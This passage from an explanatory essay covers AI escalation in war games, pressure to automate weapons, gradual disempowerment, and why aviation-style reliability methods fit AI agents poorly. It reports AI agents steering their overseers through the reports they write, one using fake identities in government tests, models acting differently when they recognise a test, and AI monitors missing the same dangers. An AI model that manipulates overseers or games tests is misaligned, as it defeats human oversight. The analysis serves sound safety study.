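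*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested what language models might recommend in a crisis. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each ran an imaginary country for 14 turns, choosing each turn from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

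Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played one another as leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, one meant for the battlefield, in about 95% of the games, and no model surrendered.

Twenty-one games is a very small sample, and the results do not predict what would happen in a real crisis. No lives were at stake, and the models may only have been continuing a story, as may also have happened in Anthropic's blackmail experiment. The researchers also decided which actions were available and how a crisis would develop, and both can make escalation more likely. People in war games sometimes use nuclear weapons too, so the 95% figure means little without a comparison with human players.

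*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparter et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and simulated teams of language models responded to the same crisis scenario between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on many choices, but the models were more aggressive on some and reacted strongly to small changes in their instructions. Both tendencies are good reasons not to rely on a model's advice in a crisis, though no government has proposed letting one launch a weapon.

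### Why rivals may automate anyway

Even if automated weapons carry these risks, a government may be reluctant to keep people in charge if its rivals might not. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that revised American targeting guidance, approved in April 2026, warns that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The guidance describes a future shift from keeping a human in the loop to letting AI start actions while people monitor it. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

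Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose between keeping human approval for their weapons and letting the weapons fire without it. In the table, higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

| | B keeps approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps approval, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by keeping it too. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by keeping approval. Whatever B does, A does better by automating, and the same is true of B. So both automate and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both kept approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Companies that drop approval points to keep their customers may face a milder version.

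An agreement can change the result if it sets a large enough penalty for automating. With these numbers, any penalty greater than 1 makes keeping approval the better choice in every case. The countries might also keep approval if they face the same choice every year. If A automates this year, it gains 1, but if B responds by automating for good, A loses 1 in every later year. Expecting that response, A has no reason to automate if it gives each year's result at least half the weight of the year before.

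Both solutions require each country to check what the other has done. Inspectors can count missile silos, but the same drone can wait for approval or fire without it, depending on a software setting. A country could promise to keep requiring approval, then change the setting on the first day of a war.

The table is also based on the assumption that automation gives an advantage, which may be false. If automated weapons often hit friendly forces, A might get only 2.5 by automating alone. A would then prefer to keep human approval as long as B did the same, and would automate only out of fear that B would. Launching nuclear weapons may be like this, because neither side gains much from letting a computer decide and both would suffer from a false alarm. That would help explain why the nuclear pledges were easier to make than rules for drones.

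Competition is already affecting how armies organise themselves. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply autonomous systems across the US armed forces (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Two months later, an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command will not necessarily use weapons that fire without approval, since autonomous vehicles can also carry supplies or look for mines.

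### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument about competition to whole societies. They think people could lose control of their future without a war, an accident or a rebellious machine. They start from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on.

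A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages can lose money if it treats workers badly, because they can strike, emigrate or earn less. Competition to cut costs could lead companies to replace most workers with AI, one job at a time. The government would then depend on taxes from a few companies that own AI systems, and with automated police and weapons, it would need fewer people to enforce its decisions. People could still vote, but a strike would no longer threaten anyone, and officials would have more reason to listen to the companies.

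Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes would reinforce one another. Companies could use their wealth to influence laws, new laws could speed up automation, and AI-generated media could make both seem normal. A country that tried to slow down might fall behind others. This could happen even if each step were profitable and legal and every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Oil-rich states are a partial test of this idea. Governments that rely on oil revenue need less from their citizens, and many of them are undemocratic. But Norway has stayed a democracy since becoming rich from oil, probably because its institutions were already strong. So dependence on citizens doesn't seem to be the only thing that keeps a government answerable to them. Norway is an imperfect comparison, however, because its government still needs people to do nearly all the country's work.

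### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower and more manageable change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting those products into wide use. Progress in the laboratory can be very fast while organisations take decades to change. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

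They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, since hospitals and banks have to test systems, train staff and satisfy regulators. They also think that people will keep control as machines take over more tasks, because more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do, monitoring it and limiting what it can access. They point out that careless companies often lose to competitors. Uber gave up developing its own self-driving cars after the death in Tempe, while more cautious rivals continued.

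Slow adoption only partly answers Kulveit and colleagues, because the loss of influence they describe could itself take decades. It gives people time to respond, but they have to notice the problem and still have the power to act. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people will keep control is more relevant, but supervising machines protects people's influence only if supervisors know enough to judge what a machine proposes and are able to refuse it. If they approve nearly everything, people may still do the supervising but have little influence over the decisions.

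Financial markets provide some evidence for each side. Trading firms automated quickly because each needed to match its rivals' speed, which fits the argument about competition. But regulators introduced new trading halts within weeks of the Flash Crash, and people still set the rules for the trading programs. Regulators could respond this way because the crash was sudden, public and easy to measure. A slow decline in how much governments need their citizens would be none of these things. Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis also excludes military AI, where secrecy is greatest and no regulator has authority over the competitors.

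## How far does the comparison with autopilots hold?

Autopilots show that people will trust their lives to a machine that acts on its own sensor readings if it does the job faster or more steadily than they could. They also show that a machine without malice or a mind can make decisions, and that those decisions can kill people. MCAS, an automated flight-control system, crashed two airliners by acting on false angle-of-attack readings.

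Flying became very safe while computers took over more of it. Engineers may not be able to manage capable AI agents in the same way, because autopilots differ from these agents in ways that matter for safety, and aviation's methods of establishing reliability depend on some of those differences.

### Six differences

The table compares altitude hold with an agent that can run commands and use the internet.

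| | Altitude hold | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| How people set the goal | As a number | As a request in ordinary language |
| Available actions | Limited elevator movements | Anything its tools can do |
| Source of its behaviour | A rule that engineers wrote | Training |
| Influence on the overseer | Through fixed displays and warnings | Through text it writes for that person |
| How far a failure spreads | Usually one aircraft | Potentially to other systems and agents |
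| Who answers for it | Mainly the manufacturer, airline and crew | Unsettled between developer, product maker and customer |

A pilot who sets the autopilot to hold 10,000 feet has stated the whole goal. The autopilot may act on a wrong altitude reading, but it can't misinterpret the request. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a customer database leaves nearly everything unsaid, such as whether old records matter, and the agent fills the gaps with what it learned in training. Training can also give an agent goals that nobody stated, as it did with the agent that collected keys instead of opening chests.

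Engineers can list everything altitude hold can do, because it only moves the elevator and they limit how far. They can also work out from its rule what it will do when the plane is 60 feet below its target altitude. An agent that writes and runs code can combine commands in more ways than anyone could list. Researchers understand only part of what happens inside its network, so they mostly have to run the agent to find out what it will do.

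The stall warning on flight 447 misled the pilots, but a cockpit warning behaves the same way for every crew, so engineers can find and correct the flaw. An agent writes new explanations for each reader and may be able to predict how that reader will respond. Wheeler cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that one can control a self-controlling being by controlling the outside factors that make it act predictably. An agent could steer its overseer this way. It could do so by accident, if training has rewarded summaries that are easy to approve, or on purpose, like the agent that used fake identities in the UK government's tests.

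A sensor failure on one airliner doesn't affect the others. Thousands of aircraft may share a flaw, as the A320s with the L104 software did, but a separate event has to trigger it on each one. Connected agents, by contrast, can pass a failure on to each other, as they did at Hugging Face.

Responsibility for a machine's mistakes is also much clearer in aviation than it is for AI agents. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) says that when a machine takes over a pilot's task, responsibility shifts to the people who designed the machine, and that an AI system is not itself accountable for anything. The FAA avoids calling AI a copilot because pilots might then expect it to fail the way a person does.

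Some machines don't fit these distinctions neatly. Emergency Autoland chooses its own airport. The collision-avoidance equipment on the aircraft at Überlingen used rules that engineers had designed around particular scenarios, but its successor, ACAS X, uses risk models developed through machine learning. Among AI agents, the one that prepares insurance requests always does its steps in the same order, and the one that investigates software faults can't change the software. Narrow permissions make an agent much more like an autopilot in what it can do and how far a failure can spread. They have less effect on the goals it has learned or its influence on people who read its reports.

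### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators require any failure that could destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can confirm this rate by flying the aircraft, because by the earlier 3/n rule, 95% confidence would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years for one aircraft. The A330 and A340 had flown about 28 million hours in total by the time of the report on Qantas flight 72. Even if no such failure had occurred in that time, this would show only that the rate was below one in nine million hours.

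Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, looked for ways round this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

They also considered whether engineers could keep testing a program, fix each fault they found, and predict its reliability from the rate of improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If improvement continued at that pace, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach aviation's standard, and the last would take about 340,000 years of running to appear. Anyone who hopes to make AI safe by correcting faults as they appear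 faces the same problem, because a rare and disastrous fault may not show up early, as frequent ones do.

Engineers therefore rely on analysing the design. They work out how each part could fail and what would follow, then add backups so that no single failure is catastrophic. Suppose an aircraft has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails on average once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in 10 billion. Engineers can't test for something that rare, but they can test the failure rate of a single pump. About 300,000 hours without a failure would support that failure rate for one type of pump, and 34 pumps running continuously would complete those hours between them in a year.

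The calculation depends on the assumption that failures are independent, which is reasonable for equipment in separate housings with separate power supplies, but not for software. Three copies of one program contain the same mistakes. Two copies can outvote a third that a stray particle has corrupted, but all three will give the same wrong answer when the program itself is wrong.

### Why separate programs can fail together

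Engineers can have three teams each write their own version of a program, then use the answer that most versions agree on. Suppose each version makes one calculation a second and gets one in a million wrong. A single version would fail about every 280 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would be wrong on the same calculation only about once in 93 million hours.

But programmers make similar mistakes, often in the same difficult parts of a problem. If one in 100 of each version's errors came from a mistake that all three share, the voting system would fail about once in 28,000 hours, more than 3,000 times as often as in the first calculation.

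John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs to test whether they would fail independently. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that such experiments work only with fairly unreliable programs, because very reliable ones fail too rarely for anyone to observe enough failures in a lifetime. Three versions could run together for 100 years without a shared error and still fall far short of aviation's standard.

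This matters for AI agents because developers increasingly use a second AI model to check the first. If both models learned from similar data, they may overlook the same dangers. Anthropic's experiment suggested that people and an automated check also tend to miss the same commands. A developer has to show that two checks fail independently before multiplying their miss rates to estimate how often both will miss a danger.

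Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could prove how much separate versions helped, not that they were useless. On a NASA web page, Butler argues that engineers must use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler add that engineers must design a system with such proofs in mind, for example by limiting the number of interacting parts. Developers of large neural networks have done almost the opposite, building systems with huge numbers of interacting parts.

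A proof also can't show that the specification is right. MCAS mostly did what Boeing had specified, but the specification was dangerous. Saying that a design meets the one-in-a-billion target is therefore a judgement, and it can be badly wrong.

In one respect, agents are easier to test than aircraft. A developer running 100,000 copies of an agent at once on simulated ten-minute tasks could complete 3 billion tasks in about seven months. But somebody would have to judge whether the agent had done anything dangerous in each one, and the simulated tasks would have to resemble real ones. Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test, whereas altitude hold responds in the same way to the same readings in a simulator and in the air.

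Agents whose mistakes people can easily undo don't need to meet anything like aviation's standard. The comparison with autopilots is least reassuring for agents that could cause irreversible harm. Those agents would need a very low failure rate, but their developers don't have enough realistic tests or a design they can analyse.

### How aviation regulators treat machine learning

Aviation regulators face a small version of this problem when a manufacturer wants to put a neural network in an aircraft. Software standards assume that engineers can trace each requirement for the aircraft to the code that implements it. According to the FAA, machine learning prevents this tracing. Engineers can specify what a network should achieve, but they can't derive its thousands of internal numbers from that specification or explain what each one contributes.

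One standard check on software testing is also of little use for neural networks. Testers normally make sure that their tests run every part of a program, which can expose forgotten code like Knight Capital's Power Peg. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), point out that every input uses the whole of a neural network to some degree. A single test can therefore reach 100% coverage and prove almost nothing about whether the network works.

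Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, describe how the two main regulators have responded. Europe's EASA began with general guidance. At first, it plans to exclude learned components from the two most critical of aviation's five grades, which cover failures with catastrophic or hazardous effects. It will also accept only networks trained on labelled examples before installation, which rules out learning in flight.

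The FAA approves projects one at a time. An early example is software from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends a cruising altitude. A small neural network replaces a slower calculation, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins and the FAA chose a function whose failure would do little harm so they could work out what evidence should be required for a learned component.

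The FAA separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue. It suggested in 2024 that common methods for approving the first kind in highly critical roles might be possible within three to five years. It expected the second kind to remain a research topic for longer, because a regulator can't inspect each new version of a system that keeps changing. Wheeler writes that learning machines that start out identical may respond differently to the same situation if their experiences differ. Many AI agents fall between the FAA's categories. The underlying model may stay fixed, but an agent that keeps notes from earlier jobs can come to behave differently than it did in its tests.

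Another approach is to have a simpler program monitor a learned one and take over whenever the learned program's output leaves a safe range. The FAA is studying this but asks why engineers don't use the backup all the time if it can guarantee safety. One answer is that the backup may be safe but not very useful, like a pilot who can only pull up. The method should work for an agent's spending limit, which a simple program can check. It would be much harder to write a simple program that detects whether an agent is misleading its user.

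Neither regulator had finished its rules by September 2026. EASA published a first proposal in November 2025, according to its paper for an international conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March, but EASA had yet to respond, and that a second proposal for particular areas of aviation would follow. In June, EASA released draft guidance that also covers operations where the person using the system is remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

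Standards bodies have been slow too. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target for publishing a shared standard on machine learning. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still lists the standard as under development. An American research report from the same month, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), concludes that safety-critical uses need significant advances in assurance and certification. AVweb (2026) reports that the FAA and EASA agreed in 2026 to bring their approval procedures for new technology closer together.

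EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and expects developers to show that the person can realistically perform their role when things go wrong.

These conditions are demanding for networks that often only recognise a runway or suggest an altitude. Developers of coding agents need no such approval, and Anthropic could make auto mode the default based on its own tests. The higher stakes in aviation justify much of this difference, but not all of it, because some companies also give agents access to systems that many people depend on.

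### Driverless cars as an intermediate case

Like AI agents, driverless cars use trained networks to recognise their surroundings, and they meet situations that nobody could list in advance. They are closer to autopilots in other ways, because their passengers give them a simple goal, the cars can only steer, accelerate and brake, and a crash usually involves only one driverless car.

Acubed's *Why Direct to Autonomy*, an article about an Airbus project to build self-piloted air taxis, argues that flying is in many ways easier to automate than driving. A car constantly meets pedestrians, debris and other cars, but it can often brake to avoid them. An aircraft meets far fewer hazards and can go around them in three dimensions, although an accident is usually much worse. Like a car, an AI agent may constantly meet hazards, but it may not always be able to stop safely. An agent can stop without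 harm while reading files, for example, but if it stops halfway through moving a company's records, it could leave them unusable.

Researchers can compare driverless cars with human drivers more directly than they can test for an airliner's one-in-a-billion failure, because people crash fairly often. Evidence on deaths still takes a long time to collect. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. If injury crashes were 100 times as common, 3 million miles without an injury crash would be enough to show the same for injuries. A company may therefore be able to show that its cars injure fewer people long before it can show that they kill fewer.

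The comparison also has to cover the same conditions. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles overall, but only one on slow city streets in good weather. A driverless fleet that operates only in those conditions and has 1.2 injury crashes per million miles looks 40% safer than human drivers, although it is 20% more dangerous than human drivers in the same conditions. The fleet can also look more dangerous than it is, because human drivers don't report many minor crashes, while a company may record every contact its cars make. A major software update can also make part of the fleet's record out of date.

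These difficulties are manageable, since researchers can match the streets, the weather and the severity of crashes. A fair comparison would be harder to make for AI agents. Nobody counts how many live databases human programmers delete per million commands, and agents do such varied work that an average rate would be little help in judging any one job.

Acubed describes two ways to develop a vehicle that needs no driver. In the first, a person sits ready to take over and does less as the system improves. The Tempe crash shows the weakness of this approach, and Acubed argues that the problem would be worse in an aircraft, where there is even less to keep a person alert. In the second, the vehicle has no human backup from the start but operates only where engineers can test it extensively, such as on a few fixed routes between controlled landing sites. Its developers then widen those limits.

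Airbus's team preferred the second route partly for commercial reasons, because a safety pilot adds cost and takes up capacity, but the argument about attention is still sound. Developers of general-purpose coding agents have mostly taken the first route. They start the agent on a wide range of work with a person to approve it, then ask that person less often. An agent on the second route might begin with a few tools in a sealed sandbox and gain others only after extensive tests. It would be less useful at first, but its safety would depend much less on a person's attention.
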